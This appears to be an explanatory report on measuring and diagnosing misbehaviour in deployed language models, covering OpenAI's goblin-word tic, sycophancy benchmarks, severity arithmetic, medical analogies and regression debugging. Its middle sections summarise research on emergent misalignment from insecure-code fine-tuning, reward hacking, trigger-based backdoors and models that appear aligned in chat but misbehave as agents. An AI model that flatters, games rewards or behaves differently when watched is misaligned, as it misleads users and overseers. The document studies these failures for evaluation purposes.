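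OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Suppose the chance that a Nerdy reply mentions a goblin rose from 2% to 6%. At the ratio above, the chance for any other reply would rise from about 0.026% to 0.077%. Both chances would triple, so Nerdy replies would still account for two-thirds of the mentions, and a developer who watched only that share would not notice that the habit was growing in other replies too.

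OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mentioned creatures. Developers then used model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

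OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. Giving Nerdy's users ordinary replies would have cut mentions by about two-thirds with no change in the weights. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had outside Nerdy, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant. To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

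### When the traffic changes

OpenAI changed the mix of replies that ChatGPT produced when it retired Nerdy, and the number of goblin mentions fell. A change in the mix can also make an unchanged model look worse, as in the example of the Swahili speakers. Suppose a model fails on 1% of general questions and 10% of legal ones. If more lawyers use it and legal questions grow from 5% to 15% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 1.45% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%) to 2.35%.

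A developer can separate the two kinds of change. If primes mark the later period, the change in the overall rate is

Σ (*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ + Σ *w*′ᵢ(*p*′ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the effect of the mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changes in the rates. In the example, the mix accounts for all 0.9 percentage points.

A change in the mix of traffic can also hide a regression. Suppose legal questions fall from 15% of traffic to 5% while an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.4% on general questions and from 10% to 14% on legal ones. The overall rate falls from 2.35% to 2.03%, although the model has become 40% worse at both. If the developer recalculates the new rate with the old traffic shares, it gets 3.29%, which shows the regression. Epidemiologists make the same kind of adjustment for age when they compare death rates between countries.

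Splitting the data by domain does not fully protect against changes in the mix of questions, because the mix can also change within a domain. If lawyers start using the model and ask harder questions than the tenants and drivers who used it before, the failure rate on legal questions will rise even though the model has not changed. A developer can avoid this problem by running the same questions on both dates. But a fixed set of questions gradually stops resembling what people ask, so the developer also needs to measure failure rates in live use.

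### Whether sycophancy is one trait

Anyone who counts the domains in which a behaviour appears assumes that it is the same behaviour in each. This is easy to check when the behaviour is mentioning goblins. It is harder to check for sycophancy, because people use the word for agreeing with a false claim, praising bad work, and taking the user's side in a quarrel. If these rise and fall together, a developer can test one and draw conclusions about the others.

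Researchers studying sycophancy have mostly tested open capitulation on facts, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 44 covered this behaviour. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy, particularly when a model defers through its tone or by softening criticism.

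A model's sycophancy ranking can reverse depending on the test. SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when it gives advice, ranks it as the least sycophantic. A rank depends partly on which other models are in the comparison, but Ye and colleagues found a similar conflict over a single model, GPT-5, though the two findings can both be true. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce GPT-5's sycophancy, while ELEPHANT still showed substantial sycophancy in open-ended advice.

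*Syco-bench* gives several models four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Scores on the different tests are only weakly related across models. *PARROT* (2025) puts the correlations below 0.3, so scores on one test account for less than 9% of the variation in scores on another. According to the benchmark's page, the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or some of them may not measure it well.

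Noise is another possible explanation. The correlation an evaluator observes is approximately

*r* × √(*a* × *b*)

where *r* is the true correlation and *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning how well each agrees with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3. Correlations can also be too high. In Keough's audit of Gemini, replies with worse scores for sycophancy tended to have worse scores for truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40. But one judge gave both scores at the same time, so he did not treat this as independent evidence that flattery makes a model less accurate.

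Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, avoided some of these problems by measuring the internal activity of open-weight models. They subtracted the average activity when a behaviour was absent from the average when it was present, which gave each behaviour a direction in the model's internal space. In Qwen3-30B, agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one had almost identical directions in the early layers (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both. When the researchers shifted the model's activity along the direction for false agreement, the model agreed with more false claims but didn't praise users more.

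The main datasets used simple arithmetic and facts, with praise that the researchers added, but the separation between false agreement and flattery also held in a more natural multi-turn test. This is good evidence that a developer could fix false agreement and leave flattery unchanged.

A prompt or reward that favours pleasing the user can evidently raise several behaviours together, even if each has its own mechanism. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rates conversations on three facets (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement). Models that researchers had prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three in every study. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o increased both flattery and the validation of users' doubts.

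Sycophancy is best treated as a family of behaviours that sometimes share a cause. An evaluator should name one behaviour, test it in each domain, and then repeat this for the other behaviours that matter. The questions should have the same format in every domain. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. If an evaluator used multiple-choice questions for medicine and open-ended ones for law, a gap of that size between the two domains might come entirely from the format.

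### Narrow training with broad effects

Seemingly unrelated behaviours can also change together. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AIs should enslave humans, gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology in response to harmless questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

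Betley and colleagues infer from their controls that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of the training examples. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

The effect is broad but uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked its eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, misalignment increased on all six of their benchmarks, but by 23.1 percentage points on deception and only 13.4 on their own general benchmark. In the original experiments, the insecure-code model also gave more misaligned answers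 when it had to write them as Python strings, a format that resembled its training data.

The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two random starting points for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed emergent misalignment both times. In 71% of the cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because coding skill and misalignment kept growing together in their Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence covers more models, but it doesn't guarantee a safe stopping point for a new one.

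Researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups, which attribute the effect to a misaligned persona already latent in the model, to the intent the data implies, or to the training process itself. Kaplan favours a further possibility, that fine-tuning wears away existing alignment and teaches the model little new.

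*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists several kinds of training data that have produced the effect, including examples of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well. Reward hacking can happen in ordinary training, which weakens the objection that no developer trains a product only on bad code. OpenAI's goblins were a harmless example of the same general pattern, since a reward meant for one personality affected the others. The 2026 paper also reports an argument that narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in benign data.

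Training on a model's outputs may spread such traits further. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The new model could still become misaligned. This is a good reason for OpenAI to count how often its next model mentions goblins, though it doesn't show that this habit can be passed on through data filtered for the word.

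### Whether a broad problem must lie in the weights

A problem that appears across many domains can come from the weights, but it can also come from the system prompt, examples in the conversation or serving faults. The weights produce every reply, and in emergent misalignment a change to them had effects in many unrelated domains. A system prompt also precedes every conversation in a product, whatever the topic. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which examples of bad medical or security advice, placed in the conversation, made 2% to 17% of a model's answers misaligned without any training. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 damaged answers on many subjects while the weights stayed the same.

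Breadth is stronger evidence for one cause when other causes would be unlikely to produce the behaviour in all the same places. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the weights and the system prompt are equally likely to be at fault. To use invented figures, a fault in the weights might produce the behaviour across many topics 60% of the time, and a fault in the prompt 50% of the time. Finding the behaviour across many topics then raises the probability that the weights are responsible only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%. Now suppose instead that the behaviour appears in three products with the same weights but different system prompts. If a fault in the weights would cause this 60% of the time and a fault in one prompt only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. The evaluator would still need to check whether the three products run on the same servers, because a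 server fault could also affect all three.

A problem that appears only in narrow circumstances can still lie in the weights. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Developers can also create this pattern by accident when they try to fix a broad problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations lowered the rate of misalignment, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, some of them entirely benign. In an experiment that Kaplan recounts, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

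In March 2026, mentions of goblins also looked like a narrow problem with an obvious cause in a prompt. Two-thirds of them came from one personality, whose instructions called for playful language, and mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew that personality. GPT-5.5 then produced more goblin mentions, even though it had never been given that prompt.

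## How serious the behaviour is at scale

OpenAI's models mentioned goblins in many kinds of conversation and did almost no harm by it, so a count of affected domains can't show how serious a behaviour is. Nor can a statistical test. Suppose a developer grades ten million replies from each of two versions of a model and finds a fault in 2.00% of the older version's replies and 2.02% of the newer version's. The difference is about 3.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it amounts to only one extra bad reply in 5,000. Users won't notice that increase if the fault is a needless compliment, but it matters if the fault is a wrong drug dose, because the newer version gave 2,000 more of them.

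### Statistical and clinical significance

Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because a large trial can detect a benefit too small for any patient to feel. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* explains that statistical significance depends partly on sample size, while clinical relevance concerns what a treatment does for patients and whether it should change their care.

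Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt developed the minimal clinically important difference to make scores on quality-of-life questionnaires easier to interpret. According to *Minimally important difference in cost savings*, it is the smallest difference that people perceive as beneficial and that would change how a patient is managed. Researchers can set it by consensus, calculate it from the statistical spread of the scores, or use an anchor, which is an independent measure whose meaning is already clear. For example, they might ask patients whether they feel "a little better" and see how far the scores of those who say yes have moved. *The anchor design of anchor-based method* (Zhang, Xi and Huang, 2023) reviews 340 articles on this approach. An anchor has the advantage of reflecting something patients care about, whereas the spread of the scores can only show that a change is large compared with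 the noise.

A developer that wants to tolerate changes of up to 5 points on a safety test needs an anchor too. It could ask doctors to read conversations from several versions of the model, without seeing the scores, and say when the advice is bad enough for them to step in. User ratings would be a poor anchor for sycophancy, since the users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic April 2025 update in the A/B test seemed to like it. The threshold may also depend on the starting point. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% turns a fault that most people never see into one they see regularly, while a rise from 40% to 41% changes little.

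Psychotherapists have a similar problem with individual patients. The method they use most often, according to *Validity of clinically significant change classifications yielded by Jacobson-Truax and Hageman-Arrindell methods*, has two steps. They check whether the patient's score has changed by more than measurement error, and whether it has moved from the dysfunctional range into the functional one. For the first step, they calculate the reliable change index,

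(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / *s*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the scores before and after treatment and *s* is the standard error of the difference. *The circle of security parenting and parental conflict*, a case study that applies the method, treats an index of 1.96 or more as reliable. Patients who pass both steps have recovered. Those who improve reliably but stay in the dysfunctional range have only improved. The others are unchanged or, if they have reliably got worse, have deteriorated.

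The distinction between improving and recovering is useful for judging a rollback. Suppose a model flattered users in 15% of 1,000 independent replies, then did so in 5% of another 1,000 after the developer restored the old version. The standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points, so the index is 7.6 and the change is clearly reliable. But if the developer considers anything above 1% unacceptable, the model has improved without recovering.

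The 1% in this example is harder to justify than the 1.96. Therapists can work out a functional range from people who don't need treatment. There is no comparable group of healthy models, since almost every model researchers have examined is sycophantic to some degree. A developer that used the market average as its cut-off would be approving whatever habits the models on the market share.

### Distress, impairment and dysfunction

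The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, often makes harm part of the diagnosis, usually by requiring "clinically significant distress or impairment" in a person's social life, work or other important activities. *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria* found this wording in 103 of the manual's 192 categories, and some version of the requirement in 163.

This requirement matters most where mild symptoms are common and not pathological in themselves. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* describes its drawbacks. Some people who fall below the threshold are as distressed and disabled as those above it, and estimates of how common mental disorders are can differ several-fold depending on whether they include mild cases. The requirement also works poorly for a patient who hears commands from God but functions well and isn't distressed. *What is a mental disorder?* notes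 that DSM-5 leaves some room for such cases by saying that disorders are "usually" associated with distress or impairment.

Rates of model misbehaviour have the same weakness. A grader that counts every warm phrase as sycophancy will report a far higher rate than one that counts only endorsements of dangerous plans, so a developer should publish separate figures for mild and serious cases. Much like the patient who hears voices but functions well, a model that invents a citation the user then catches has an obvious fault that did no damage this time.

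The psychiatric researcher Jerome Wakefield proposed that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction". Under his definition, quoted in *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?*, a disorder must harm the person by the standards of their culture and result from some internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function. A reading disorder qualifies because a mechanism has failed, but illiteracy doesn't, because the person may never have been taught to read. According to *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?*, Wakefield required harm because otherwise any deviation from a scientific standard could count as a disorder, even in someone who is neither suffering nor impaired. He also required dysfunction so that psychiatrists couldn't label behaviour as sick merely because society disapproves of it.

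In *Defining Mental Disorder*, a collection of responses to Wakefield, Faucher and Forest describe philosophers as notably sceptical of his view. The book covers dysfunctions that do no harm and the question of where normal variation ends. Fagerberg reviews it in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept* and disputes Wakefield's account of the concept of disorder, which holds that people start from clear cases and assume that these share some hidden nature.

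Wakefield's evolutionary account of function is especially problematic for language models. He holds that a mechanism's function is the effect that explains why natural selection preserved it, and the closest thing a model has to natural selection is training. GPT-4o's April 2025 update rewarded replies that users liked. If flattery earned that reward, then by his account flattery would be the model's function and honesty would be a malfunction. A developer's written specification is a better guide to function because it records what the developer wanted. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its published specification, the Model Spec, to state more explicitly that its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

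### Whether the patient is the user or the model

In Wakefield's definition of disorder, the same person has the dysfunction and suffers the harm. When a model misbehaves, it departs from its specification and someone else gets hurt. The patient in the medical comparison could therefore be either the model or the person harmed, and the choice leads to different judgements when a departure does no harm or when harm occurs without a departure.

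If a behaviour counts as a disorder when the developer didn't intend it, the goblins were a disorder, and a companion app that draws lonely people away from their friends is healthy as long as it works exactly as designed. If we judge by harm to users instead, the app is the serious case and the goblins hardly matter.

Severity should be measured by the harm to people, who aren't always users, as the earlier example of harsh performance reviews shows. An evaluator can see that a user has stopped taking their medication without settling whether a model can suffer. A harmful behaviour is no less severe because the company wrote it into the specification. The specification is still useful for finding faults, because even a harmless departure from it can reveal a problem in training that might later affect something important.

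Assessing a deployed model's behaviour is more like recalling a contaminated medicine than examining a sick patient. The manufacturer investigates the tablets but measures the harm to the people who took them.

### Adding up the harm

The simplest estimate of the total harm, *H*, is

*H* = *s* × *r* × *n* × *t*

where *s* is the harm per occurrence, *r* is the rate per reply, *n* is the number of replies a day and *t* is the number of days. This calculation is a synthesis of ordinary risk arithmetic, and AI developers have no agreed unit for *s*. It is still useful for comparing faults of similar severity in the same product, because *s* and *n* then cancel out.

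Suppose a model gives ten million replies a day. A regression that affects 10% of replies for 3 days produces 3 million bad replies, while a tendency that affects 1% of replies for a year produces 36.5 million. If the bad replies are equally severe, the tendency does about twelve times as much harm. Its total matches the regression's after 30 days, probably long after complaints about the regression have stopped.

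When a regression worsens a chronic tendency, the harm it adds is only the increase over the old rate. If flattery rises from 5% to 15% for four days, the increase is 10 percentage points times four days, or 40 percentage-point-days. Over a year, the original 5% adds up to 1,825, about 46 times as much. A developer that reviews those four days at length but leaves the 5% alone has dealt with the smaller part of the problem.

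The same calculation can show when a fault did most of its damage. In Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong machines started at 0.8%. If it stayed there for the 24 days from 5 to 29 August, the total was about 19 percentage-point-days. At the peak of 16%, the fault would have reached the same total in just over a day. These figures measure misrouted requests, many of which may still have received acceptable answers.

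Multiplying the average fault rate by the average harm per fault can badly underestimate the harm when the most vulnerable people also encounter the fault most often. Suppose a bad reply does 1,000 units of harm to the most vulnerable 0.1% of users and 1 unit to everyone else. If the fault appears in 1% of replies for all users, the average harm per reply is about 0.02 units. If the overall rate is still 1% but vulnerable users, who tend to have longer conversations, encounter the fault in 10% of their replies, the average harm is about 0.11 units, over five times as much. Calculating the harm separately for each group and then adding the results avoids this error.

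Repetition can also increase the harm. Ten flattering replies to ten people probably do less damage than ten in a row to someone planning to quit their job. But over a year, some users learn to check a model's citations, which reduces the harm from each invented one. A sudden regression gives users no time to adapt. People can also only adapt to faults they notice, and they often don't notice flattery.

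The sum fails altogether for rare, irreversible harms. Suppose an annoying phrase appears in 10% of ten million daily replies, and one reply a day contributes to a death. If a death is a million times worse than an annoyance, the two faults are equally serious. If it is a billion times worse, the fatal fault is a thousand times more serious. The comparison depends entirely on this ratio, which nobody can measure. A death is also permanent, unlike a user's irritation, and no later improvement to the model can make up for it.

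Developers also can't easily show that a fatal fault is absent. If graders find no cases in 300,000 independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 cases a day in a product that sends 100 million replies daily. Developers should therefore use the sum for harms that people can recover from, and investigate even one credible case of an irreversible harm.

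### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress and how well the model responds to them. News reports tended to focus on the number of users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. About 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

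These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use chatbots for the same things as everyone else. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or follow the same people over time. A calculation of severity can use the figures to estimate how many vulnerable users are exposed to the model, but they don't measure how often it fails those users.

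OpenAI reported the failures separately. It estimated that, compared with the version released on 15 August, an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that didn't fully comply with its guidelines by 65% both in difficult mental-health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But OpenAI didn't publish failure rates in ordinary use, so outsiders can't tell how many people received bad replies. If 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning received one each week before the update, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000. If 1% did, it would leave 4,200. The non-compliant replies may also range from clumsily worded to dangerous.

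OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives absolute scores for the August version and the one deployed on 3 October. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27% score doesn't mean that the August model failed 73% of distressed users. This selection also exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the old model will have failed some of the chosen cases by chance, and even an unchanged model would do better on those the second time.

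Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies as a check that didn't rely on automated graders. OpenAI reports that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The reviewers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes severity hard to measure precisely.

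The October version also hallucinated slightly more often on one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI found that the rate rose from 49% to 52% on about 4,000 short questions. That is roughly 2.7 standard errors, so the rise is probably real. The test doesn't show whether the rise matters in practice, because it gives every wrong answer the same weight.

### Recall classes and serious incidents

Regulators have scales for rating harm that don't require assigning a numerical value to a death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts product recalls into three classes. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. A Class II product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote probability of causing serious harm. A Class III product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

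The European Union's AI Act has a single threshold, the "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

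The table rates three invented faults on both scales and by the sum of rate and duration. The FDA designed its classes for products such as food, drugs and medical devices, so they are only a comparison here.

| Fault | Percentage-point-days | Closest recall class | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty flattery in 1% of replies for a year | 365 | III | No |
| Cooking advice that causes brief stomach upsets, in 0.01% of replies for a month | 0.3 | II | No |
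| Encouragement of suicide in one reply per 10 million for a year | 0.004 | I or II | Yes, if it leads to death or serious harm |

The sum ranks the faults in the reverse order of the recall classes because it leaves out the harm per occurrence. The suicide case could be in either Class I or Class II because "remote" is ambiguous at this scale. The probability of serious harm from any one reply is tiny, but a product that sends 100 million replies a day can be expected to send ten such replies a day, which makes serious harm to someone likely. A developer that borrowed these classes would have to decide whether to judge the probability per user or across all users. Judging it across all users is safer for a popular chatbot.

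The AI Act's definition has the opposite weakness to the sum, because a fault that slightly worsens millions of people's decisions may never produce an outcome that qualifies. The definition also covers only outcomes that have already occurred, whereas the FDA can put a product in Class I before anyone is hurt. A developer that waited for a serious incident before judging a fault severe would recognise the worst faults only after they had hurt people.

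### Medical frameworks for AI faults

Several researchers have proposed whole medical systems for AI, rather than borrowing individual ideas from medicine. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) treats AI faults as diseases that need screening, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Its prototype manual, DSA-1, lists 45 disorders in nine chapters. This system is the most useful of them for judging severity, because it links medical terms to risk assessment. How common a disease is corresponds to the probability of a fault, and its severity to the fault's impact. The accuracy of a diagnostic test relates to how easily the fault can be detected.

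In one example, the framework gives a severity grade of four to a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused a man of murder. But it relies on incident databases, academic papers and media reports, which favour striking, English-language cases and can't show how often a fault occurs. Its creators built the list of disorders from several drafts made with the help of language models and edited it by hand, without a consensus of experts. They acknowledge that the entries for some disorders don't yet fully separate symptoms from diagnostic criteria.

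*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) describes 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, with names such as "Parasitic Hyperempathy" for putting a user's comfort ahead of accuracy. To test the categories, the researchers asked 12 colleagues to read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and choose one of three possible diagnoses for each. On average, participants chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, well above the roughly 48% expected if all 12 had guessed at random. But choosing from three diagnoses is much easier than choosing from 32. Two participants who described themselves as experts had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, but a single pair is very little evidence.

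Agreement on a label also doesn't show that the label is right. *Psychopathia Machinalis* reserves "pathology" for persistent patterns that go beyond simple bugs. Yet its test cases include a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Engineers could explain both as ordinary software faults, and a psychiatric name adds nothing to that explanation.

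*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a complete discipline with 15 branches, from model anatomy to therapeutics. It includes a working tool for scanning a model's internals, but Jeong says the part about treatment is entirely theoretical. M-CARE, his collection of case reports, is more practical. Each report has 13 sections, including one for alternative diagnoses, and a rating for the strength of the evidence.

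The ratings show how early this work is. Of the 20 cases, eight are at Level 1 (self-reports and anecdotes), and all eight come from one AI agent's self-reports. Eleven are at Level 2 (structured observation with partial controls). One, which tested how prompts affect play in games, is at Level 3 (controlled experiment). None is at Level 4, which requires another research group to replicate the result. Jeong acknowledges that a single group documented every case, and that several of the agent's supposed conditions may be aspects of a single condition. Some ratings look generous. For example, he puts the GPT-4o rollback at Level 2 without any measurements of his own.

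M-CARE gives severity ratings to only one category of cases, and those ratings mostly reflect how far the behaviour moved rather than how much it harmed users. It rates a change of 1.1 percentage points as "mild" and a fall in cooperation from 95% to 20% in a game as "categorical", although the fall harmed nobody. The GPT-4o update, which reached real users, has no severity rating. M-CARE's evidence levels are still worth copying, because a claim about a model's behaviour is easier to judge when readers are told what evidence supports it.

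### Whether medical language assumes a healthy norm

Calling something a disorder requires an idea of health. *Psychopathia Machinalis* explicitly assumes a baseline of "normative machine coherence", which includes keeping to intended goals and ethical constraints. But the company that sells a commercial model largely decides what is intended, so by that standard a model that manipulates customers as instructed could look healthier than one that refuses. A model also has no natural state to return to, because training produced its behaviour as an assistant from the start.

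Psychiatrists have made this mistake with people. *Mental Disorder* cites "drapetomania", a diagnosis for enslaved Americans who wanted to escape, and "sluggish schizophrenia", which Soviet psychiatrists applied to political dissidents. Both diagnoses treated disobedience as illness. The danger for AI is similar but less cruel. *Psychopathia Machinalis* includes a test case about Google's image generator, which produced Black and Asian Vikings in 2024, and one of the possible diagnoses is a syndrome of excessive morality. Deciding how much morality is excessive requires both political and technical judgement.

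Jeong answers a related charge, that using medical language means treating models as people. He argues that medicine is a method for looking after any complex system whose internal state can't be observed directly, and that using it doesn't imply that models are alive or conscious. In M-CARE he adds that terms such as "delusion" are analogies. This is a fair reply to that charge, but it leaves open the question of who sets the norm. Doctors can know a great deal about a patient's internal state and still disagree about whether the patient is ill.

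A better reply is that the norm can be challenged. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, argued that homosexuality should not be classed as a disorder because many gay people reported no distress and showed no general impairment. *What is in a name?* quotes the DSM-III definition of a disorder, which also excluded disturbances that lie only in the relationship between an individual and society. The equivalent for AI would be not to call a behaviour a fault merely because it inconveniences the developer or operator.

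Much of the medical vocabulary, such as "acute" and "chronic", can be applied without deciding what a good model would do. Judging severity does require a standard, and the developer should state it along with the measurement. Other people can check and dispute a statement like "The model endorsed stopping prescribed medication in 0.2% of conversations about it, against its published rules and the advice of the doctors who reviewed them", whereas "The model has a sycophancy disorder" doesn't tell them what standard was used.

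## Whether the cause lies in the weights, the prompt or the surrounding software

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic eventually found three causes, all in the product around the model, so retraining the model would not have helped. A new prompt would likewise not have fixed the routing fault in Anthropic's servers the year before. The developer has to find the faulty layer before it can fix the problem, and the symptoms are a poor guide because a fault in almost any layer can make a model seem careless or forgetful.

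The weights, the prompt or the surrounding software is a cause of a regression if restoring its earlier version, and changing nothing else, lowers the failure rate. With a chronic tendency, there may be no better earlier version to restore, so the developer has to try an alternative, such as the same prompt without the line suspected of causing the behaviour, or the same prompt with another model's weights.

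### Changing one layer at a time

The quickest check is to send the same requests through the product and directly through the API, which bypasses the product's system prompt and harness. If only the product fails, the cause is probably in one of those two. If both fail, the cause is most likely in the weights or the serving stack. The settings have to match, because a product may use a lower reasoning setting than a direct request does. A clean result on one cloud also doesn't rule out a fault on another. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, for example, was far rarer on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

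The evaluator then fixes the versions, using a dated snapshot instead of an alias, and compares the old snapshot with the new one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in each request and putting each question to each model 50 times. Changing the model can change the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, as well as the weights. Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer, and Anthropic says the same text can produce up to 35% more tokens than with Opus 4.6. A harness that condenses a session after a fixed number of tokens could therefore do so earlier with the new model.

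The evaluator then changes the prompt and the harness while holding the weights fixed. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) investigates why Claude Opus 5.5 accepted far fewer research papers than Opus 4.6 as a peer reviewer. Without a sentence meant to calibrate the ratings, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Restoring that sentence and replacing Claude Code's system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6 to 57% but left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. Across these and other changes, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 percentage points. The gap between the versions stayed between 43 and 79 points, so the model version was its main cause.

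Ablation can narrow the search within a layer. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed parts of a harness one at a time and ran each version on the same 241 simulated science tasks. Without the agent's memory of earlier steps, the error the paper had linked to that memory appeared in 48 tasks instead of 14. Without the checks on proposed actions, a different error appeared in 30 tasks instead of none. These differences are large, but smaller ones would mean little because each reduced version ran only once.

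Removing one part at a time can miss a cause. Suppose two lines in a prompt both tell the model to be brief, and either is enough to make it skip important steps. Removing either line alone changes nothing because the other still makes the model skip steps, so both look harmless. The developer has to remove both and then restore each on its own.

If the fault is in the weights, the developer can look for the part of training that produced it, as OpenAI did when it found that the reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured mentions of goblins. Outsiders rarely see the rewards. Even the developer may find that no single reward was responsible. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, for example, seems to have come from several changes that each looked harmless on their own.

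### When two layers act together

Suppose a developer releases new weights and a new system prompt on the same day, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 12%. The developer then tests all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2% | 3% |
| New weights | 4% | 12% |

The new prompt alone adds 1 percentage point, and the new weights alone add 2. If these effects were separate, the new version would fail 5% of the time. The other 7 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction:

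*r*₁₁ − *r*₁₀ − *r*₀₁ + *r*₀₀ = 12 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 7

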